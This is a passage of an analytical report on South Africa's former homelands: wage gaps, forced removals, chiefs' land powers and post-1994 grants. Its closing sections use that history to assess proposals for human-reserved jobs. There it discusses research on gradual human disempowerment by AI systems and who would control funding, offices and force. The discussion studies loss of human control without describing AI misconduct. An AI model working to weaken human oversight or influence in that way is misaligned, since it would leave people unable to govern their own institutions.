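A district can have low wages simply because it is far from customers. Mudiriza and Edwards tried to separate this disadvantage from anything specific to the homelands. They divided South Africa into 354 districts and calculated each one's market access, which is the total income of all the places its firms could sell to, with less weight for places further away. Then they estimated an equation of this form for the censuses of 1996, 2001 and 2011:

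log wage = constant + b × log market access + homeland gap + other factors

Average wages in homeland districts were 14 percent lower than elsewhere in 1996 and 19 percent lower in 2011. After adjustment for workers' education, unemployment and the share of jobs in mining, the gap was 11.8 percent in 1996, 24.3 percent in 2001 and 13.3 percent in 2011.

Mudiriza and Edwards describe the gap as rising, but the jump in 2001 makes it hard to see a trend. When they combined the three censuses, they found no significant change over time. In that estimate the gap was about 15 percent in the four nominally independent homelands and 21 percent in the other six.

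Growth in the cities did little to raise wages even a short distance away. In the 2011 estimates, a 10 percent increase in market access right next to a district raised its wages by 3.1 percent, but the same increase ten kilometers away raised them by less than half a percent. Wages are still low in the parts of the former KwaNdebele, Bophuthatswana and Lebowa that are close to high-wage districts around Johannesburg and Pretoria.

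The census is an imperfect source on wages because it recorded income in broad bands and included grants and remittances, although Mudiriza and Edwards show that wages made up over 90 percent of workers' income. They counted a district as homeland if at least 30 percent of its area had belonged to one. The wage gap was smaller when they used a 70 percent threshold.

A more serious limitation is that wages describe only people with jobs. At most 20 percent of working-age adults in homeland districts had one, compared with about 41 percent elsewhere. With wages 19 percent lower as well, earnings per working-age adult come to

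(0.20 × 0.81) ÷ 0.41 = 0.40

or about 40 percent of the level in the rest of the country. Most of this difference comes from missing jobs. Minimum wages, which vary little between regions, may help explain why the gap in pay was smaller for unskilled workers than for skilled ones.

### What the borders do to the estimates

Conquest first shaped the homeland borders, and Abel's *Long-Run Effects of Forced Resettlement* also attributes them to the location of resources and the interests of white farmers. A simple comparison of places inside and outside the borders therefore mixes the effects of homeland policy with the effects of the land itself.

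This could bias the estimates in either direction. If white South Africa kept the land with the best prospects, the homelands would have been poorer under any policy, and the comparison exaggerates the policy's harm. But the homelands get more rain than the rest of the country, and districts with more rain tend to have higher wages. When Mudiriza and Edwards accounted for rainfall, their estimate of the homeland gap rose from 19 to 25 percent.

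Early settlement is another reason to think that the homelands could have been richer. After the wars and migrations of the early nineteenth century, known as the mfecane, many people moved to rugged, rainy country where they could farm and defend themselves, and much of this land later became part of the homelands. Densely settled places usually attract industry, and South Africa's big cities grew up in such areas, but the homelands industrialized less. Von Fintel (2018), in *Long-run spatial inequality in South Africa*, estimated how much of today's inequality between places comes from early settlement and how much from the later restrictions on land and movement. With both taken into account, the homeland wage gap reversed. Von Fintel concluded that without the restrictions, the homelands would probably have become high-wage economies.

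Mudiriza and Edwards found that the gap remained after they allowed for market access, but they took today's markets as given. Von Fintel asks where the markets would have been without the restrictions, which is a more interesting question but much harder to answer, because there is no South Africa without the land acts to compare with. The hills that protected people from raiders also made roads and railways expensive. It seems safer to conclude that the restrictions deprived the homelands of a good deal of industry than that the Transkei would have become rich without them.

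Comparing homeland districts with their neighbors across the border should remove some of the differences in soil and climate, but apartheid changed those neighbors too. In *The Long-Run Effects of South Africa’s Forced Resettlements on Employment Outcomes*, Lochmann, Rao and Rossi compared districts that lost different numbers of people to removals. The districts closest to the homelands lost the most, and in 2011 a larger share of their people had no job. The result suggests that removals also damaged the places people had to leave.

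These districts also differ from the rest in ways other than removals, which weakens the comparison. After the pass laws ended, people looking for work could move from a homeland to the nearest town outside it. Such moves would raise the share of people without jobs in these districts even if the removals had done no lasting damage there.

Neighboring districts are a poor guide to what South Africa would have been like without homelands. Mudiriza and Edwards estimate that wages were about 9 percent below the expected level in districts just outside the borders and about 21 percent below it in most homelands. Comparing only the two sides of the border would show a gap of about 13 percent, which understates the homelands' shortfall.

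### The children of the removals

*Moved to Poverty?* (Carrillo, Charris and Iglesias, 2022) studies people who moved from white areas to the homelands as children. It compares them with people of the same age who were born in the same homeland. The government formally established the homelands at different dates, and many removals followed, so the paper uses these dates to predict each child's age on arrival.

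A predicted move at the age of nine reduced schooling by about 0.55 years, or 11 percent of the average. Childhood moves also made people 20 percent less likely to work as adults and lowered their income by 5.6 percent. People already past school age when their homeland was established showed no such loss of schooling, as one would expect if the move was the cause. Children who moved to areas with especially low schooling levels lost more schooling. From this, the study estimates that about 70 percent of the lost schooling came from the new surroundings and the rest from things such as lost property.

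The dates were not random either, since the government established a homeland once it had officials in place and chiefs who would cooperate. Comparing people within the same homeland removes much of this problem, but the locals are an imperfect comparison group because newcomers crowded their schools too. If the locals also learned less as a result, the estimate is too low. The census data identify only the migrants who were still in a homeland. Many people went back to the towns illegally, and if these were the more successful ones, the estimate is too high.

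Abel used surveys from 2000 to 2010 to compare trust among people living near former resettlement camps with trust among people in adjacent parts of the same homeland. About a fifth of people in the adjacent areas said that most people can be trusted. Those near the camps were 7.7 percentage points more likely to say so, and they also reported 30 percent less physical violence.

Abel's explanation is that removal made people more equal and gave them a common identity. Families lost their property and could not bring their cattle, formerly a mark of status, and officials gave each family a plot of standard size. The camps were also more ethnically mixed than their surroundings, although the policy was meant to separate ethnic groups. In the camp areas, trust between groups was higher where diversity was greater.

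Officials chose the sites of the camps, so these places may have differed from the start. Abel found that migration, urban growth and distance from the homeland border did not explain the result. Everyone in the comparison lived in a homeland, so it cannot show how the homelands affected trust overall. But it is evidence that the removals did not leave only broken communities behind. Some of the people who lost most in schooling and income may also have ended up with neighbors they could rely on.

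### The chiefs stay

The homeland governments disappeared in 1994, but the chiefs, whom earlier governments had made paid agents of the state, kept their posts. South Africa's constitution recognizes traditional leadership in sections 211 and 212. In most former homelands, the state or a trust still owns much of the land, and families hold their fields and house sites without title deeds. They often need the chief's approval to get a plot, and sometimes a letter from him to prove where they live.

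The Traditional Leadership and Governance Framework Act of 2003 turned the tribal authorities created under the 1951 law into "traditional councils", largely within their old boundaries. Voters were to elect 40 percent of each council, almost the same share as in the Transkei's assembly of 1963, and the senior chief would select the rest. A third of the members had to be women. Provinces held many of the elections late, and some not at all.

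Keeping the boundaries most affected people who had never accepted the chief assigned to them. Some belonged to communities that had bought their land together before 1913 or had been forcibly moved to a homeland. They remained under the chief the apartheid government had put over the area and could change chiefs only by moving away.

Parliament tried to give the councils formal control of communal land in 2004, but the Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2010 because Parliament had passed it using the wrong procedure. The Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act of 2019 replaced the 2003 framework. SAnews' *National Assembly passes Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2019) lists the act's aims as combining the existing laws on traditional leaders and recognizing, for the first time, the Khoi-San, who are descendants of the region's earliest hunters and herders.

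The most disputed part of the act, section 24, let councils sign agreements with companies and other outside bodies. A council had to consult the community first but did not need the consent of the families whose land was at stake. Rural activists and land rights groups argued that the act extended chiefs' powers over land, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *Constitutional Court Declares the Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act Unconstitutional* (2023).

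### A law that is invalid and still in force

Constance Mogale, the Land Access Movement of South Africa and others challenged the 2019 act in the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously in their favor in May 2023. The judges found that Parliament had "overwhelmingly failed in facilitating public participation", according to GroundUp's *Not enough public participation*. As in 2010, the court ruled on how Parliament had passed the law and did not decide whether chiefs should have these powers.

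The court suspended its order for two years so that Parliament could pass the act properly or replace it. Parliament did neither, and two months before the deadline the government asked for more time. Venter (2025), in *ConCourt gives government two more years to fix unconstitutional Khoi-San Leadership Act*, reports that the court criticized the reasons for the delay but agreed for the sake of Khoi-San communities. The new deadline is May 2027.

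The act therefore continues to operate. When the government announced in February 2026 that President Cyril Ramaphosa would address the National House of Traditional and Khoi-San Leaders, it cited a section of the invalid act as the legal basis for the speech.

The government introduced a replacement bill in April 2026, and the public had until 14 August to comment on it, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Have Your Say* (2026). In May, members of the committee handling the bill complained that it ignored land and mineral rights, and the department replied that these were other ministers' responsibility (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The committee also sent back the plan for public hearings because it did not show clearly enough how Parliament would reach Khoi-San communities. A parliamentary progress list from late August showed no stage after May.

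Parliament will probably struggle to meet the deadline. Because the bill affects the provinces, both houses must follow a slower procedure. Bills of this kind took an average of 34 months in the previous parliamentary term, according to Polity's *COGTA committee to set out next steps for processing Coalitions Bill* (2026). At that pace, this one would pass in early 2029. Parliament could move faster, but the last version failed because its hearings were rushed.

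### For and against the chiefs

Chiefs do work that the state would otherwise have to pay someone else to do, or leave undone. A chief's court sits near people's homes, uses their language and charges little, and nobody needs a lawyer. Taking a quarrel over a boundary or a stray cow to the magistrate in town can cost more than the dispute is worth. Many rural people also regard their chief as legitimate despite what the apartheid government did with the office, and even the rebels of the 1950s mostly wanted to keep chieftainship.

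Some royal leaders think the state still gives them too little standing. In November 2026, allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported that Mathole Motshekga, a senior royal figure, had called for the constitution to distinguish kings and queens from chiefs. He argues that colonial influence shaped how South African law treats African monarchies.

The case against giving traditional councils authority over land is strongest where the land is valuable. In the former Bophuthatswana, a platinum company dealt with the Bakgatla traditional council and then got a court order to evict families from a farm that their ancestors had pooled their money to buy. The Constitutional Court overturned the eviction in 2018, relying partly on a 1996 law that protects informal land rights. Parliament passed that law as a temporary measure and has renewed it every year since.

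A month later, the High Court ruled on Xolobeni, on the Pondoland coast, where a company wanted to mine titanium from the dunes. The court held that the minister could not grant a mining right without the community's full and informed consent. *Maqoma's unfinished question* (Maqoma, 2026) traces the dispute to the frontier wars, when the Xhosa chief Maqoma fought to keep his people's land. Traditional leaders were on both sides. The local chief had become a director of a company involved in the project, while a headwoman, Duduzile Baleni, led the residents' court case.

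In KwaZulu, the Ingonyama Trust persuaded residents to sign leases and pay rent for land that their families had long occupied. A court found this unlawful in 2021 and ordered the trust to refund the rent. In all three cases people who objected could win, but only with lawyers and years of litigation. A law that required the consent of the affected families before anyone signed would have spared them most of this. Because such a law would not require abolishing the chiefs' courts, much of the argument for chiefs could still hold.

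### Chiefs and the ANC vote

Politicians have had an electoral reason to leave the chiefs' powers alone. In *Agents of the Regime?* (2018), Daniel de Kadt and Horacio Larreguy compared election results on either side of the old homeland borders and found that the ANC did better on the side where chiefs governed. They describe this as an exchange in which the party looked after the chiefs and the chiefs used their influence to bring in votes.

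The comparison has the same problem as the wage studies, because the areas on either side of the borders differ in more than whether they have chiefs. Households inside the former homelands depend more on grants, and many voters credit the ANC with these, so they might support the party without any pressure from a chief. The two sides can also differ in language and in memories of apartheid.

Chiefs cannot decide an election on their own. In 2024 the ANC lost its national majority but still won more than 60 percent of the vote in the Eastern Cape and Limpopo, which contain the former Transkei, Ciskei, Venda and Gazankulu and most of Lebowa. In KwaZulu-Natal, where chiefs are at least as prominent, it won less than a fifth.

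### What the vote changed

Homeland governments had depended on money that Pretoria could withhold. After 1994, much of the money for these areas went directly to residents, who had a legal right to it. White governments had long paid Africans smaller pensions than whites, and equalized them only in 1993, when the end of white rule was near. The elected government kept pensions equal and added a grant for children in 1998. An old woman in the former Transkei now receives the same state pension as one in Johannesburg, and she does not lose it if her chief or province comes into conflict with the government. Lochmann cites research that found the grants substantially reduced hunger and poverty in the former homelands.

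Services improved as well. The share of homeland households using electricity for lighting rose from 26 percent in 1996 to 75 percent in 2011. By 2014 hunger had fallen to about the national level, and people had much better access to clinics and mobile phones, though access to piped water still lagged behind.

South Africa's economy grew by about 4 percent a year for most of the 2000s, but employment in the former homelands did not systematically improve. One reason is that people there live in scattered settlements with poor transport, far from the cities. A firm that moved in would have to provide roads, reliable water and trained workers that other firms would also use, so each firm has reason to wait for another to move first. Municipalities have little local business to tax and depend largely on transfers, much as the homeland governments did.

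The government tried to attract private investment to poor regions, with mixed results. The Maputo Corridor, a transport and investment program linking the Johannesburg region to the port of Maputo in Mozambique, created about 65,000 jobs between 1996 and 2001, some of them in former homelands. A similar program on the Transkei's Wild Coast was much less successful. Lochmann concludes that the state has in effect compensated people in the former homelands for the lack of work. Voters could get grants and power lines from the national budget, but they had no comparable way to attract employers.

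## What the homelands suggest for human-run sectors beside AI-run ones

Few adults in the former homelands have jobs, and what they get from the state depends more on their votes and legal rights than on their work. People in many other places could be in a similar position if AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work. One response would be a human-run sector, a part of the economy or government where people do the work and make the decisions because a law or subsidy reserves those roles for them. This might preserve some human influence, but it might also leave people with offices and titles while AI systems, or the people who own them, make the important decisions elsewhere.

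The homelands were also separate institutions beside a stronger economy, so their history is relevant to this question. The writers on AI discussed below do not make this comparison, which is this report's inference from South African history, as are the five questions and the budget example that follow. The comparison is about who controls an institution, not what people suffered. No proposal to protect jobs involves anything like the forced removals, the pass arrests or the deaths of children at Dimbaza.

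### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they could not run without them, and that this would not last if the dependence ended. A company that needs workers has to offer them something. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and it needs some of them to staff its offices and army. These reasons weaken if AI systems can do the work, make the decisions, produce the art and even provide companionship. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, as each company or ministry replaces people because machines are more competitive. People with less economic power then have less influence over politics and culture, which they might have used to slow the process.

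The same thing could happen inside a government that still holds elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes officials who come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills to challenge those decisions, so handing over more looks sensible. In the end they still have votes and formal authority but little actual power. The homelands had a small-scale version of this, in budgets that African ministers could not fully follow.

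*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. It finds little support for this in their paper and cites a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy issues by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who concluded that a majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized interests.

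South Africa is a harder case for the argument than the United States. Its mines and farms needed African workers so badly that employers complained of shortages for decades, and the state responded with taxes, passes and compounds. This need did not make institutions serve African workers, but it helped the workers once they could organize, because they could withhold their labor. After 1994, employers had little use for most people in the former homelands, but these people could vote, and they got equal pensions, electricity and better access to clinics.

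This does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who are concerned with whole societies over a long period. South Africa's economy still ran on human work after 1994, and workers' leverage had helped win the vote. But the history suggests that being useful protects people poorly if they lack political rights, and that such rights can protect people for at least a few decades even when they are not useful to employers.

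### Proposals to keep work and offices for people

In August 2026 Bill Gates proposed a category of work called "Human Reserved". According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), it would cover occupations or tasks that a society chooses to leave to people even when AI or robots could do them. Some work would be protected permanently, and Gates mentioned childcare and jury service as work to which people are clearly better suited. Other work would be protected temporarily, such as the jobs of factory workers late in their careers who could not realistically start again in another field. He would not ban AI completely in education and health care, and protected workers could use it to do more.

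Gates, in *Guest essay*, gives both economic and moral reasons. A 55-year-old who has always worked in construction may not find a job in elder care fulfilling. A robot could tell a patient that their disease is incurable, but he thinks it should not. He also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge by. American employers now pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off the cost of a robot right away.

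Gates told Axios that in "a very extreme form" of the plan he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first, but no more, which would still leave most jobs open to AI from the start. Press accounts differ on how he would enforce the plan. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* describes the mechanism as a tax rather than a ban, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) lists bans among his solutions. The difference matters because a company that saves enough by replacing its workers can pay the tax and replace them anyway. The Next Web also notes that Gates does not say who would choose the protected jobs, or what would happen if competing countries protected none.

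Illinois already has a narrow rule of this kind for its community colleges. The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning education* requires the faculty member who teaches a course to be a person who meets the state's qualifications. A college may not use AI as the sole source of instruction, though teachers may still use AI tools. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the measure in August 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*, one supporter said that it would protect teachers' jobs as well as education, while an opponent, Paul Jacobs, called it too vague to work. Jacobs had a point, since the word "sole" seems to allow a course in which AI does most of the teaching and a qualified person is listed as the instructor.

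*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveys other American laws and bills, which vary a good deal in what they leave to the worker. A 2025 Virginia law requires only "human involvement" in important criminal justice decisions. A federal bill would let healthcare workers override a clinical recommendation when they think that is best for the patient. An Illinois bill goes further by listing nursing tasks that AI would not be allowed to perform, including assessments and care plans.

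Khan warns that a business could use even a cursory human review as an escape clause. Washington State, for example, now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. If an insurer gave one physician 400 denials to review in an eight-hour day, the physician would have 72 seconds for each. The physician might also take the blame for the mistakes, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

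A bill in Ohio would reserve company offices and property for humans, instead of jobs. According to the Ohio Legislature's official analysis, an AI system could not be an officer, director or manager of a company, and could not own anything. The bill would presumably still allow a human director to approve whatever an AI system recommended. The legislature's page for the bill, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, lists it as introduced and sent to a House committee, but not as passed by either house.

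### Five questions about control

HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* quotes Gates saying he likes the phrase "human reserved" because it reminds him of nature reserves. The comparison also points to a problem he probably did not intend, since the animals in a nature reserve do not decide its borders or budget. People ran the homelands' offices, but the answers to five questions show how little control this gave them.

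| Question | Answer in the homelands |
|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Pretoria recognized, paid and could dismiss chiefs, who held 64 of the 109 seats in the Transkei's 1963 assembly. |
| Who funds it? | Pretoria supplied about two-thirds of the money, on average. |
| Who controls entry and exit? | Pretoria assigned people to homelands and decided who could work in the towns. |
| Who can revoke its status? | The white parliament wrote the homelands' constitutions and could end people's citizenship by statute. |
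| Who holds force? | South African officers trained and often led the homeland armies, with South Africa's own army behind them. |

Reserving an office for people does not determine whom they will serve. Most chiefs in the Transkei's assembly supported Pretoria's preferred candidate, and their jobs were at risk if they didn't. A human manager could be in a similar position if an AI-run company sets the targets and decides whether to renew the contract. Khan describes a California bill that would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance measures that might pressure them into accepting its recommendations. The ban probably mattered as much as the authority, because workers are unlikely to override a model if they lose pay for doing so.

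In a sector without a territory, nobody would need a pass, but somebody would have to decide who may hold the protected jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* describes an Illinois law that lets only licensed therapists provide psychiatric therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law is a reasonable way to protect patients, but if protected jobs were almost the only ones left, the people who issued the licenses would decide who could earn a living, much as chiefs decided who got a plot of land.

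A public body that paid most human wages could also become a monopsony. It might hold pay down without collusion or ill will, because its workers had nowhere else to work. An income that people kept after leaving, such as the pensions and grants that residents of the former homelands now receive, would make it easier to refuse a bad job.

The Illinois teaching rule is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it. Gates's protections would be temporary, and somebody would have to choose when they end. Governments might come under pressure to end them early if competitors abroad automated the same work. A constitutional rule would be harder to remove, but it would not help much if people kept the protected offices and stopped exercising judgment in them, as Sahoo fears.

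Proposals to reserve jobs barely cover the use of force, although Gates warns elsewhere in his essay that autonomous weapons will make it easier for governments to kill without a human decision. A human-run court needs someone to carry out its orders. KaNgwane could stop its transfer to Swaziland through the courts because Pretoria, despite its abuses, still sometimes obeyed them. Soldiers and police could also refuse orders, as Lucas Mangope's did in 1994. Whoever commanded an AI-run force might never face such a refusal, so who gave the orders would matter more than it did in South Africa.

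### A sector that earns 20 and spends 60

Suppose a human-run sector consists of care homes, schools and local courts. It earns 20 a year from fees and spends 60. The other 40 has to come from outside:

40 ÷ 60 = 2/3

Suppose a human-run sector spends 60, of which 40 comes from a funder and 20 from its own earnings. The funder's two-thirds share matches the homelands' average. If the funder cuts its 40 by a quarter, the sector loses 10 and has to reduce its spending by a sixth or raise its own earnings by half. The sector's leaders would know this in advance, so the funder might seldom have to make the cut.

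Homeland leaders could at least support their claim to money by pointing to the taxes that their migrants paid in white areas. People in a human-run sector might not be able to make that argument if few of them worked outside it, so their claim would have to rest on citizenship or ownership.

The form of the payment also affects how secure it is. Suppose the AI-run economy's annual output grows by 10 percent a year for ten years, from 1,000 to about 2,594.

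| Arrangement | Payment now | Payment after ten years | Share of AI-run output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | 40 | 40 | 1.5% |
| Fixed 4 percent share of output | 40 | 104 | 4% |

Under the fixed grant, the sector would become steadily less important, and 40 would buy less if land and electricity became more expensive as the economy grew. A fixed share avoids this, but only while someone enforces it. Lesotho had a treaty right to a share of customs revenue, which was more secure than a yearly grant, but South Africa could still blockade its roads. The sector could also own an endowment. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, producing 40 a year would take an endowment of 1,000, which equals the AI-run economy's entire output in the first year. That is a lot to set aside, but the sector would no longer have to ask for a grant every year.

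A tax on tokens may be a poor source for these payments. Etzioni notes in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A 1 percent tax would have raised 20 cents per million tokens at the start and less than a tenth of a cent at the end, though total revenue could still grow if people used enough additional tokens. A fixed charge of 20 cents per million tokens would not have shrunk, but by October 2024 it would have been almost three times the price of the tokens.

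Etzioni also objects that tokens do not measure lost jobs. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor might use more tokens than a system that replaces 40 call center workers. Etzioni prefers to tax labor and capital equally and spend the proceeds on retraining and topping up the pay of people who move to lower-paying jobs.

Reserving jobs for people creates another cost problem. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government projects about 765,000 openings for them each year through 2034. Etzioni argues that if the law kept this work for people without paying enough to attract them, only families who could outbid others would get care. Etzioni would let AI companions cover the hours when no aide is available, and discloses a seat on the board of a company that makes one. The point about pay holds regardless of that interest. Workers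 who lose other jobs to AI might fill some of the openings, but better pay would increase the 40 that the sector in the example needs from outside.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most worrying difference is that workers in a human-run sector might gain little by striking. South African employers could not do without Black workers, so unions had considerable leverage by the 1980s. An AI-run economy may need no human workers. If teachers and carers in a human-run sector stopped work, they would mostly hurt children and patients, and AI companies might lose nothing.

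Laws could give people some leverage by requiring, for example, a person's signature before a company denies an insurance claim or approves a merger. The people who signed could then stop these decisions by refusing. But a legislature can repeal such a requirement, whereas no law could have removed the gold mines' need for miners. People would have to protect the requirement through politics, so their vote over the wider economy would matter more than their ability to strike.

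A more hopeful difference is that Pretoria built the homelands for people it excluded from power, while the people who might work in a human-run sector in today's democracies still vote for the national government. They could help design the sector before they lose their economic leverage. Gates wants health workers, educators, community leaders and elected officials to help work out the rules, and says that AI companies should not lead. Africans in the Cape lost much of this kind of influence in 1936, when they got an advisory council in place of the common vote. People would be worse off if they had to give up their ordinary vote in exchange for a human-run sector with its own assembly.

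They could also own part of the AI-run economy. Botswana's government owned half of the country's diamond company and had far more to spend than Lesotho's, which was just as sovereign but had little to own. *Intelligence Curse* favors this broader kind of influence over the whole economy, and proposes putting AI in the hands of ordinary people, eventually aligning it to each user, and making institutions more democratic. Ownership is not enough on its own, because shareholders may not understand what AI managers are doing, and new companies can outgrow the ones people own. Landed families held much of Europe's wealth before industrialization and still lost most of their political power.

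Some people will also probably own or direct the AI companies, at least at first, while others depend on protected jobs, so the arrangement is unlikely to divide neatly between people and AI systems. The owners' position would resemble the South African government's more than any AI system's would, and they might sincerely regard the human-run sector as generous.

Most homeland residents wanted a vote in the common state and the freedom to live where there was work, rather than a better homeland. Steve Biko objected to struggling over just 13 percent of the country. Arguing about which 40 percent of jobs to reserve for people could similarly distract from who controls the other 60 percent. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, sets the much larger goal of people keeping effective control of the future even when AI outperforms them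 in essentially every domain. A human-run sector alone would not achieve this.

A human-run sector may still be worth having for other reasons. Gates's father had Alzheimer's disease, and Gates calls something in the care his father received "irreplaceably human". Many people would want a person to look after their children or sit on a jury even if they also had a vote and a share in everything else. The history of the homelands is no reason to refuse them this. Pretoria offered self-government as a substitute for a vote over the whole country, and a human-run sector would repeat that part of the history only if someone offered it in place of such a vote.
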